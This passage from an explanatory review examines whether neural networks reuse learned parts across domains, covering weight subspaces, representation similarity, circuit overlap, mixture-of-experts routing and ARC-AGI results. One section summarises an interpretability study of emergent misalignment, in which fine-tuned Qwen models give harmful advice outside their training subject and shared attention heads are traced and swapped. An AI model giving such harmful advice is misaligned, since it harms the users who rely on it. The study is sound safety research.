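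Other results point to several partial mechanisms. Sorting helped with text but not with pure code, while merging lists helped with both. In the automata experiments, web text benefited most from complex patterns, which a standard compression program could shrink to no less than 50 percent of their size. Code benefited most from patterns that shrank to 30–40 percent. Lee and colleagues note that the target data differ similarly, with web text compressing to 60–70 percent of its size and code to 32 percent. They propose matching the complexity of the abstract data to the target. The idea is sensible, but two domains are a weak test of it. Automata with only two cell values also kept improving text prediction as the amount of data grew, even though their patterns tend to be simpler, while those with ten or fifteen values levelled off.

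*Logic Before Language* (2026) describes training models first on formal derivations, which keep track of variables and the relations between them. These models reached 80 percent accuracy on linguistic tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than ordinary models. Training first on brackets did not reliably improve grammar in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, though the tests may not be comparable.

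The results suggest a few widely useful operations, such as looking things up and keeping track of changes, and others that help only in some domains, rather than one general mechanism. Any abstract data that taught a general mechanism should help almost everywhere, but stack training helped with chains of facts and not with comparisons, and in the tiny networks it cut sorting accuracy from 82.7 to 21.3 percent.

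### Who chooses the program?

This is learned sharing by the counterfactual test, because changing the abstract data changes what transfers. But people choose the program that generates the data, including how many types of bracket to use, how long the strings should be and when to stop. These choices can matter a great deal. In the tiny networks, increasing the types of bracket from 8 to 16 raised the addition score from 53.4 to 87.8 percent. Part of what the domains share is therefore a person's idea of which patterns are worth training on, as with TabPFN's artificial tables.

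People design less of the data when it comes from neural cellular automata, because the rules are random, but Lee and colleagues still chose the grid and a filter for complexity. If the best filter depends on the target domain, someone also has to adjust it for each new domain, and general problem solving is supposed to work without such redesign.

Models may eventually not need to learn the shared part from data. The January researchers suggest that, because a few lines of code can generate the data, it may be possible to write the useful structure directly into a model's starting weights, as Fittschen and colleagues did with their hand-built circuit. Once people can write down a part that networks used to learn, sharing it between domains is methodological again, like sharing convolution.

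## What similar weights and representations show

In the experiments so far, researchers shared a learned part between networks or moved it from one to another. Other experiments compare separately trained networks. If networks for different tasks end up with similar weights, or respond to the same inputs in similar ways, they may have learned something general.

Two networks can be similar without sharing what they learned, though. Suppose two agronomists each train a network on their own photographs of tomato leaves, and both networks develop nearly identical edge detectors. Neither network uses anything the other learned. If one agronomist had trained on birdsong instead, the other's network would have come out exactly the same. Sharing doesn't require similarity either, since in MUiR two blocks could use the same hypermodule and still have very different weights. Similarity suggests only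 that sharing might work, because one copy of the edge detectors could probably serve both agronomists.

### Common directions in the weights of many networks

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of more than 1,100 networks. They hypothesise that networks with the same architecture differ from each other mainly along the same few directions in each layer, whatever data they trained on.

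A small invented example shows how the method works. Four networks each have a layer with three weights:

| Network | Weights | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, −5, 2) | (−6, −8, 1) |
| B | (−1, −1, 0) | (−3, −4, −1) |
| C | (5, 7, 0) | (3, 4, −1) |
| D | (8, 11, 2) | (6, 8, 1) |

The average is (2, 3, 1). In every network, the first two weights differ from their averages in a ratio of 3 to 4, so most of the variation lies along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The networks' positions along u are −10, −5, 5 and 10. The squares of these positions add up to 250, and the squares of all the differences from the average add up to 254, so this direction explains 98 percent of the variation. Adding 10u to the average gives (8, 11, 1), which matches network D except in the last weight.

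A fifth network, E, has weights (6, 7, 3) and played no part in finding u. It differs from the average by (4, 4, 2), so its position along u is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6, and the rebuilt version is (5.36, 7.48, 1). If E still works with the rebuilt weights, the direction found in the other networks suits E as well. But 5.6 came from E's own weights after E had finished training, so the test doesn't show that the other networks helped E learn anything.

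In its simplest form, this is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Kaushik and colleagues applied it to each layer of several large collections of networks, usually leaving out the first and last layers. The table gives their results for networks they had not used to find the directions.

| Networks | Original score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral adapters (overlap with the correct answer) | 73.7 | 72.3 |
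| Vision transformers (% correct) | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50s trained from scratch (% correct) | 81.00 | 77.91 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a frozen network for one task. The collection had 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different set of written instructions. The result in the table used directions from 450 adapters. With directions from only 50, the rebuilt adapters scored 55.8, so the directions seem to depend on what the other adapters contain. Kaushik and colleagues also rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions, and these worked far worse, but this is a weak control because the leftover directions by definition explain little of the variation. It would also help to know how well Mistral does on these tasks with no adapter.

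### Networks with the same parent

Many of these networks may be similar because they started out nearly identical. If 500 networks all begin as copies of one pretrained network, and fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, their weights remain close to the original's. Any method that stores the original weights once can then rebuild all 500 networks fairly well.

This is a serious problem for the vision transformers. One figure caption describes about 500 of them as randomly initialised, but the paper's list of models describes them as fine-tuned versions of vit-base-patch16-224, a widely used pretrained network. The list also includes several networks for the same task, and at least four were trained on the same dog photographs and differ only in settings such as the learning rate. A network that wasn't used to determine the directions can therefore be closely related to one that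 was. A good control would replace each network's middle layers with those of the pretrained network, keep its own first and last layers, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

The adapters contain only the changes to Mistral, so Mistral's own weights can't directly explain why the adapters are similar. But all 500 had to work with the same frozen layers, which limits the changes that are useful. They also came from a single project, and if its training runs used the same random starting values, those values would also show up as common directions.

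Architecture is another possible explanation. Kaushik and colleagues call the directions "architecture-specific" and say that no current method can compare them between architectures. They found that a few directions dominate among vision transformers and also among GPT-2 models, but the two groups may not share any directions. They leave experiments that would separate the effects of architecture, starting weights and data to future work. A theorem in the revised version of the paper gives conditions under which two networks would end up with similar directions, but it applies only when both train on samples of the same kind of data, so it doesn't cover one network trained on photographs and another trained on DNA.

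One of their experiments does involve learned sharing. They took directions from four or five vision transformers, froze them, and trained only the positions along them for new image tasks, which meant training about 10,000 weights instead of 86 million. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 90.1 percent, compared with 92.8 for full training. On a set of flower photographs, it was also 90.1 percent, compared with 98.8. Most of this accuracy may come from the pretrained parent. Training the same number of weights along random directions would show how much the other networks contributed.

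### Networks trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50s are better evidence because each was trained from random weights instead of a common parent model. Each used a different dataset, with subjects including natural scenes, faces, medical scans and house numbers. For each of the five datasets they tested, Kaushik and colleagues found the directions from the other eight networks and used them to rebuild the ninth. Average accuracy was 56.69 percent when they kept enough directions to explain 60 percent of the variation, 77.91 percent when they kept enough to explain 80 percent, and 80.41 percent when they kept enough to explain 90 percent.

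Nine networks is very few. The researchers measure whether a collection is large and good enough for this analysis, and the ResNets scored only 0.0183. They normally require at least 0.2 for individual layers, and they treat this result as a stress test. The datasets also overlap somewhat, since ImageNet-21K contains most of the smaller ImageNet's pictures.

The analysis of these networks looked for common directions among individual kernels, the small grids of weights that make up a convolutional layer. In 36 of the 52 convolutional layers that the networks had in common, a ResNet-50 kernel is a single number. Single numbers always lie along one direction, so the test provides no evidence about those layers.

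In the other 16 layers, each kernel is a 3 × 3 grid. If the nine numbers were random and independent, explaining 80 percent of the variation would take eight of the nine possible directions. In a follow-up test, the 80 percent setting needed 2.1 million positions, or fewer than two for each 3 × 3 kernel. So the kernels have a lot in common, even between faces and medical scans.

However, the shared directions in these layers probably amount to no more than a few hundred numbers, while over ten million others came from the rebuilt network itself. The networks may share only a few simple patterns, such as a uniform patch or an edge, and researchers already knew that image networks tend to learn edge detectors. All nine networks were trained on images, so the result doesn't show that distant domains have anything in common.

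Kaushik and colleagues also tested 20 networks, again trained from scratch, that each generate one three-dimensional shape. This time they compared whole grids of weights. Rebuilding the networks raised the average distance between the generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between shapes. The rebuilt networks kept some structure but lost a good deal of accuracy.

### Comparing what networks treat as similar

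Two networks trained from scratch can also do the same thing with weights that look very different. If two units in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, many weights change but the network's output doesn't. To avoid this problem, researchers often compare representations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces for each input.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph and a written description of a lighthouse depend on the same object, so an image network and a text network could learn the same relations from them.

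Their score doesn't compare the numbers directly. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose representations were closest to it in the image network. They did the same with the captions in the text network, then counted how many of the ten matched:

score = average of (number of neighbours in common / 10)

If two of the image network's ten nearest neighbours for the lighthouse are also among the text network's ten, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance.

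Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with image networks, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. This is still well above chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

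They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option, and a preference for simple solutions narrows the choice further. They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn to judge two things as similar when they occur together more often than chance:

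K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If it rains on 10 percent of days, people carry umbrellas on 8 percent, and both happen on 6 percent, then the two coincide 7.5 times as often as they would by chance. K is the natural logarithm of 7.5, or about 2. If every event had exactly one picture and one phrase, any two pictures would occur together as often as the two matching phrases, so an image network and a text network that both learned K would agree on every similarity.

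Images and text don't always carry the same information. Huh and colleagues note that words may not fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They also limit their argument to systems that have to do well on many tasks. Specialized systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, might have little in common.

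### Correcting the scores for chance

Several kinds of similarity score can be high even when two networks have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes. Wider layers produce longer lists of numbers, which raises some scores by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the highest-scoring pair. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, they could seem to converge for these reasons alone.

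Their correction resembles Caruana's shuffled labels. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions at random, calculate the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. If 95 percent of the shuffled scores are at or below a threshold τ, the corrected score is:

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

With an invented threshold of 0.02, a score of 0.16 becomes 0.14.

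The correction had a large effect on scores that depend on the distances between all the items. The correlation between one common score of this type and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the score that counts matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

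You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that this agreement goes beyond near neighbours. They linked all the items in each network's representation into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. After correction for chance, all 204 pairs of image and text networks agreed significantly on both links and neighbours. Agreement fell sharply when they also required the lengths of the links to match. A stricter test was bound to lower agreement, but the tendency for larger models to agree more also weakened.

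The size of the collection also matters. With only 1,024 pictures, a lighthouse's nearest neighbours may be other buildings by the sea because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of networks for the same kind of data did not show this drop.

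In a large collection, an image network might match a car with others photographed from the same angle, while a text network might match it with cars of the same model. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours, agreement between the networks stayed stable as the collection grew. Image and text networks therefore seem to agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

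Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer agreed more with image networks as they improved. The captions may be partly responsible. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models and measured the correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the short Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when another model shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so the captions' quality seems to matter more than their length.

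*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) makes the related argument that noise in the captions makes two networks look less similar than they are. When Herbst and colleagues used better captions, their scores rose to just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But they used 1,024 pairs at a time, so these results don't show that the networks agree on finer details.

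### Similar representations, different answers

Even a high score doesn't mean that two networks do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that simple two-layer networks can have similar representations without computing similar outputs, and the reverse. Suppose one network's first layer produces 3 and 4, and its second layer adds them to get 7. Another network could produce 30 and 4, divide the 30 by ten before adding, and get the same answer from a different representation. A third could produce 3 and 4 but subtract them, getting a different answer from the same representation as the first.

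*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires similar representations to preserve the same information about the whole input. Two networks that meet it both have the information needed for any task based on that input. But each still needs an output layer that uses the information correctly, so this is compatible with the two-layer examples.

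It is also hard to tell what a representation is about. Two networks might both group beach photographs together, one because they show beaches and the other because they are blue and yellow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't settle what a representation is about and calls for analysis based on what a system does in a task. Removing or replacing parts of a network is one way to do this.

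### What perfect similarity could show

If researchers solved all these problems and still found that networks for photographs, text and DNA had nearly the same representations, that would be good evidence that these domains share structure and that separate networks can find it. Nobody can yet test this properly for photographs and DNA, because the score needs matched pairs. A picture of a tomato leaf and a stretch of tomato DNA could form a pair, but most pictures have no such match.

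Strong similarity would also make learned sharing easier. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear layer connected an image network to a language model well enough to produce good captions. If representations matched across many domains, a network for a new domain might be able to use existing parts after learning only a simple translation.

Similarity still wouldn't make any of the networks a general problem solver. Ten thousand single-task networks could all represent the world in the same way, and each new kind of problem would still require another network. The image networks that did well on more tasks were more alike, so similarity may be more common in more versatile systems. But those networks could also be alike because they were larger or had better training data.

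A language model's agreement with image networks isn't even a reliable sign of its ability. Herbst and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly (0.73) with scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They suggest that images and text both contain factual knowledge about the world, which helps more with science questions than with mathematical reasoning.

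A more direct test would compare networks that have the same size and accuracy but differ in how closely their weights or representations match those of networks from other domains. Researchers could count how many examples each network needs to learn an unfamiliar kind of problem. If the networks that matched more closely needed fewer examples, similarity would be evidence of the efficient learning that Chollet's definition requires.

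## Whether one network reuses the same part for different tasks

Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses one learned part for several tasks. They can remove a part by setting its weights or its output to zero, replace it with a different part, or copy its output from one run of the network into another. If removing a part makes the network worse at two tasks, both tasks depend on it, so the network reuses that part. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test by resetting the attention layers of models trained on cellular automata.

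Reuse across tasks can be very weak evidence of general problem solving. Every task uses matrix multiplication, for example. Removing almost any large part of a network does some damage, so researchers need to compare the effect of removing the shared part with that of removing random parts of the same size. They also need to check whether removing it ruins tasks that shouldn't need it.

### Learning to add twice

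Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to take four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Both sums need the same operation on numbers from the same range, so ideally the network would learn a single adder and use it for both. However, each pair of numbers had its own input and output units.

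After training the network, the researchers froze its weights and gave each one a switch that either kept it or set it to zero. They then trained the switches to keep as few weights as possible while the network still got the first sum right. The weights that remained were the ones needed for the first sum. Reversing all the switches removes only those weights, so if both sums relied on one adder, both should fail.

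A feed-forward network processes all its inputs at once and can't use one adder for two sums at the same time, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time. They also tested an LSTM, which works in steps and could have used one adder twice. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. Random guessing would give 1 percent accuracy.

| Network | Weights removed | First sum | Second sum |
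|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | those for the first sum | 20 | 94 |
| Feed-forward | those for the second sum | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | those for the first sum | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | those for the second sum | 99 | 2 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | those for the first sum | 4 | 96 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | those for the second sum | 99 | 3 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. In another experiment, networks had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. These networks shared weights between the operations, mostly in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

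Their explanation is that ordinary networks are bad at routing information. To use one adder for both pairs, a network has to bring numbers from different inputs to the same place in the same format, then send each result to the right output. But the weights that move information also transform it, and the networks rarely learned to move it without changing its format, so learning a second adder was apparently easier.

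The researchers found the same problem with handwritten digits. They scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order for each task, so a new first layer could undo the scrambling and the later layers could stay the same. They gave each task a new first layer, froze the weights that earlier tasks had used, and let training use either those weights or unused ones. The tasks shared few weights until the unused ones ran out. When the researchers started each new task with a strong preference for the old weights, the later layers did share heavily, so sharing was possible even though ordinary training hadn't produced it.

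Separate weights can also limit how well a network handles new combinations of things it knows. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then kept only the weights needed for a set of commands that never combined "jump" with other words. Those commands still illustrated all the rules, but the reduced networks did badly on the missing combinations. The full networks must have been using extra weights for those combinations instead of applying the same rules to every command.

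These results support part of Meyerson and Miikkulainen's case for MUiR. If training doesn't merge two copies of an adder by itself, a method that searches for parts to merge could reduce the number of weights and training examples needed. The results also show that a network can learn several tasks without sharing much between them.

### Two language tasks with similar circuits

There is more evidence of reuse in language models. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". In the other, it reads about three objects of different colours and has to name the colour of one. Both tasks involve finding an earlier word and copying it.

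A circuit is the set of parts in a model that perform a particular task. To find the attention heads in each circuit, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on pairs of texts with different answers, such as one in which Tom gives the book and one in which Anna does. They copied a single head's output from one run into the other and measured how much this shifted the model's output between the two answers. They then worked backwards from the heads with the largest effects to find the earlier heads that influenced them.

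The circuits for the names task and the colours task had 32 heads between them, and 25 of these, or 78 percent, were in both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would have about two in common. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in their middle heads. In the names task, "inhibition heads" steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in the colours task, other heads steer them towards the right object.

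GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6 percent of the colour questions right, although it always named one of the three colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours about equally. Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 81.5 percent. Doing the same with one more head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, raised accuracy to 93.7 percent.

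The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model. But it shows that the connection between the inhibition heads and the copying heads works outside the names task. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the copying heads attended to those colours less, as expected from the names circuit.

It's less clear whether the 25 common heads are specific to copying. Merullo and colleagues mention that a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater, found in a smaller version of GPT-2, shares almost no heads with the names circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this more systematically on five newer models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They found a circuit for each task, then compared the damage from removing it with the damage from removing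 the circuits for the other five tasks.

When a circuit consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. For most tasks, the circuits mattered more than random sets of parts of the same size, so these parts were important to nearly every task rather than specific to one. In one model, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were feed-forward layers.

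Circuits made of individual neurons, by contrast, hardly overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own neurons lowered the score on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. The same model can therefore appear to reuse almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the size of the parts examined.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', didn't separate a shared method from parts that every task needs. The criticism is fair but applies only partly to the 78 percent figure, because that figure counts attention heads and leaves out the feed-forward layers that caused much of the overlap in the newer models. Removing the 25 heads and testing GPT-2 Medium on an unrelated task would settle the matter more directly.

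### One feature for many sums

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a clearer case of reuse in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They divided the activity inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns they label by looking at the texts in which each is active. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it leads to an answer ending in 5.

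The same feature was active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where the model had to predict when an observation that began at minute 6 would end. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature does the addition.

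The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important in all three. When they suppressed the features for opposites and put in features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. This required six times the features' normal strength, so the test is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

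This model reused an addition feature, whereas Csordás and colleagues' networks learned to add twice. One likely reason for the difference is that a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. It receives the numbers in a table and in a journal reference as the same kinds of token, and it outputs the answers in the same way. People designed this common format, which removes much of the routing problem. Language models also have a huge amount to learn, so they may have less spare capacity for duplicates. Nobody has tested which reason matters more.

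Reuse is only partial, even within arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a small core of important neurons that language models use for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. Less important neurons tend to serve only one format.

The amount of overlap may also affect performance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) covers 13 models, whose median accuracy was 87.4 percent on sums written in digits and 36.4 percent on sums written in English words. The overlap between the circuits for the two formats averaged 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that about a quarter of each circuit was also in the other. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (r = 0.75). Better models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy, so the correlation doesn't prove that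 sharing improves accuracy. Still, Meyerson and Miikkulainen's argument relies on this kind of link between reuse and flexibility.

### The same task in pictures and in text

Sums written in digits and sums written in words are both text, but Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared text with pictures in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave three models that accept both pictures and text five tasks in each form, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words.

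The researchers divided each circuit into the parts that process the picture or list, the parts that process the question, and the parts that produce the answer. They measured overlap on a scale where 0 percent is the overlap expected between random circuits and 100 percent means the circuits are identical. Overlap was close to 0 percent for the picture or list, 12 percent for the question and 38 percent for the answer, with an average of 18 percent. The 12 percent is surprisingly low, because the question was almost word for word the same in both forms.

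Nikankin and colleagues next replaced the question-processing parts of the picture circuit with those from the text circuit, and kept everything outside this combined circuit from contributing useful information. The combined circuit worked nearly as well as the original. The answer-producing parts were interchangeable too, but swapping the parts that process the picture or list hurt performance as much as substituting random parts.

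So the models often had different parts that could do the same job, similar to the two adders in Csordás and colleagues' networks. Two tasks may therefore need the same operation even when the parts they use overlap little, and a model may use separate parts for them even when those parts are interchangeable. Even overlap in the parts that produce the answer may reveal little about problem solving. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this concern about two tasks with "yes" or "no" answers, which may share only the step that produces those words.

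Part of the difficulty with pictures seems to be their format. A picture's representation gradually becomes more like that of the matching text as it passes through the layers, but mostly after the model has already used the information. When the researchers copied the picture's representation from later layers back into earlier ones, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between pictures and text. They chose the layers that worked best, which may exaggerate the gain. Doing the same with text helped less in about 79 percent of cases, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. This fits Csordás and colleagues' explanation that networks can't easily share a part until the inputs reach it in the same format.

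### The standing committee

Reuse is easier to observe in mixture-of-experts language models. Each layer has dozens of small sub-networks, like the MultiModel's experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. One might expect different experts to handle law and chemistry.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little sign that experts specialise by subject in three models. They grouped MMLU questions into nine subject areas and listed the experts that the router favoured most in each. The overlap between areas averaged about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 in all three models. In OLMoE, which uses eight of its 64 experts at a time, two areas therefore shared more than seven of their top eight experts on average. Two random sets of eight would share one on average.

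Among the favoured experts, Wang and colleagues identified a "standing committee" of one to five per layer that ranked consistently high across subjects. In some layers, the committee received up to 70 percent of the total routing weight. If these experts do general reasoning, this would be strong evidence of reuse across subjects.

However, the researchers normally recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each question. If the questions all ended with the same words, such as "Answer:", similar routing would be unsurprising whatever the subject. *MoEXViz* (2026) reports much less overlap in OLMoE's final layer, where six of the top eight experts differed between biomedical and legal prompts. This comparison covers only one pair of subjects in one layer, but it suggests that the figure of 0.87 depends on the prompts and on where in the text the routing is recorded.

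Wang and colleagues also found that the tokens sent to the committee were mostly words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", along with question marks, while technical terms went to many different experts. The researchers describe the committee as controlling both reasoning and grammar. The evidence for grammar is much better, since a question word can show that a question is coming without any reasoning about the answer. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) similarly attributes part of the sharing between domains to types of token that occur in all of them, but finds that experts favour particular domains even on those tokens.

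The committee's members also changed with the kind of text. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees. But in the 14 layers they report for both kinds of text, only eight of the 28 members for web pages were also members for exam questions. A general problem-solving core should have changed less, although the change of languages may explain some of the difference.

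To test what the committee does, the researchers blocked its members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and let the remaining experts take over. The table shows the MMLU results in percent. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out questions the model didn't answer.

| Committee blocked in | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
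| no layer | 39 | 58 | 3 | 40 |
| layer 1 | 19 | 46 | 35 | 29 |
| layer 10 | 9 | 55 | 36 | 14 |
| layer 26 | 3 | 59 | 38 | 5 |

The committee clearly matters, but blocking it doesn't seem to simply remove knowledge or reasoning. With the committee blocked in layer 26, the model answered 5 percent of MMLU questions correctly, while picking at random among the four options would give about 25 percent. The model probably often failed to produce a usable answer at all, which also fits the jump in unanswered questions. The experiment can't distinguish losing the ability to work out an answer from losing the ability to write one down.

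The test also had no random control, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Blocking other experts that receive equally large routing weights might do just as much harm. The test therefore shows that the model depends on these experts in every subject, but not that they do anything special.

Other removal studies differ on how specialised experts are. *What Gets Activated* (2026) describes experts as functionally specialised and identifies "driver experts" with especially large effects on the model's output. The effects were largest in the middle layers in all three domains it covers. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that most of the apparent specialisation disappeared in a removal test on Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after the test. Unspecialised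 experts aren't necessarily general problem solvers, because each may just do a small part of many computations.

### Transplants between fine-tuned models

Researchers can also test whether two parts do the same job by putting one in the other's place. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this with three versions of the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They had fine-tuned one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Each version also gave harmful answers to questions outside its training subject, an effect called emergent misalignment.

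For each version, the researchers ranked 368 attention heads by how much their output pushed the original model towards harmful answers, and kept the top five. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Three sets of five heads drawn at random would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful but coherent.

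| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The chosen heads therefore contribute to the harmful answers, especially in the finance and sports versions. For the transplant, the researchers used only the three common heads and moved their output from one fine-tuned version to another. They gave both versions the same fixed answers and measured S, how strongly a version preferred a harmful answer to a harmless one:

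recovery = (S with transplanted heads − S with original heads) / (S with own heads − S with original heads)

For example, the finance version had an average S of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical version's heads. The medical heads restored 0.070 of the 0.120 the finance version had lost, or 58 percent. Haseeb and Tahir calculated recovery for each question and averaged the results, which gives 0.59. The other five transplants had average recoveries between 0.83 and 1.19, so heads trained on one subject could largely replace heads trained on another.

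But this result is much less surprising given that all three versions have the same parent, as do many of the networks in Kaushik and colleagues' study. Each of the three heads probably had the same role in all the versions from the start. The transplant shows that training on different subjects changed the behaviour of the same inherited heads in similar ways, but it can't show that networks trained separately on medicine and finance would develop interchangeable parts.

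The test was also small, with nine questions, and the medical version had written all the fixed answers. The transplants had no random control of their own, and the researchers didn't try heads from the harmless medical version they had also trained. If those heads had restored as much of the preference for harmful answers, the effect would have come from fine-tuning in general.

The experiment moved the heads' output between the models, so the donor had to process the same text alongside the recipient. That output can reflect changes anywhere earlier in the donor, and moving the heads' weights alone might have much less effect. Fittschen and colleagues' transplant of an induction circuit was more demanding in this respect, because they moved the weights themselves.

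## Transfer between subjects in today's large models

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics about the equations of fluid flow. The company's AI found the proof, and the whole result is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can also work out how to play games that nobody has explained to it.

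Those games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests that use unfamiliar problems. In the first two, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids, infers the rule that changes one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. In the third, the player has to explore a game to discover its rules and goal. The table gives some of the percentage scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
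|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |

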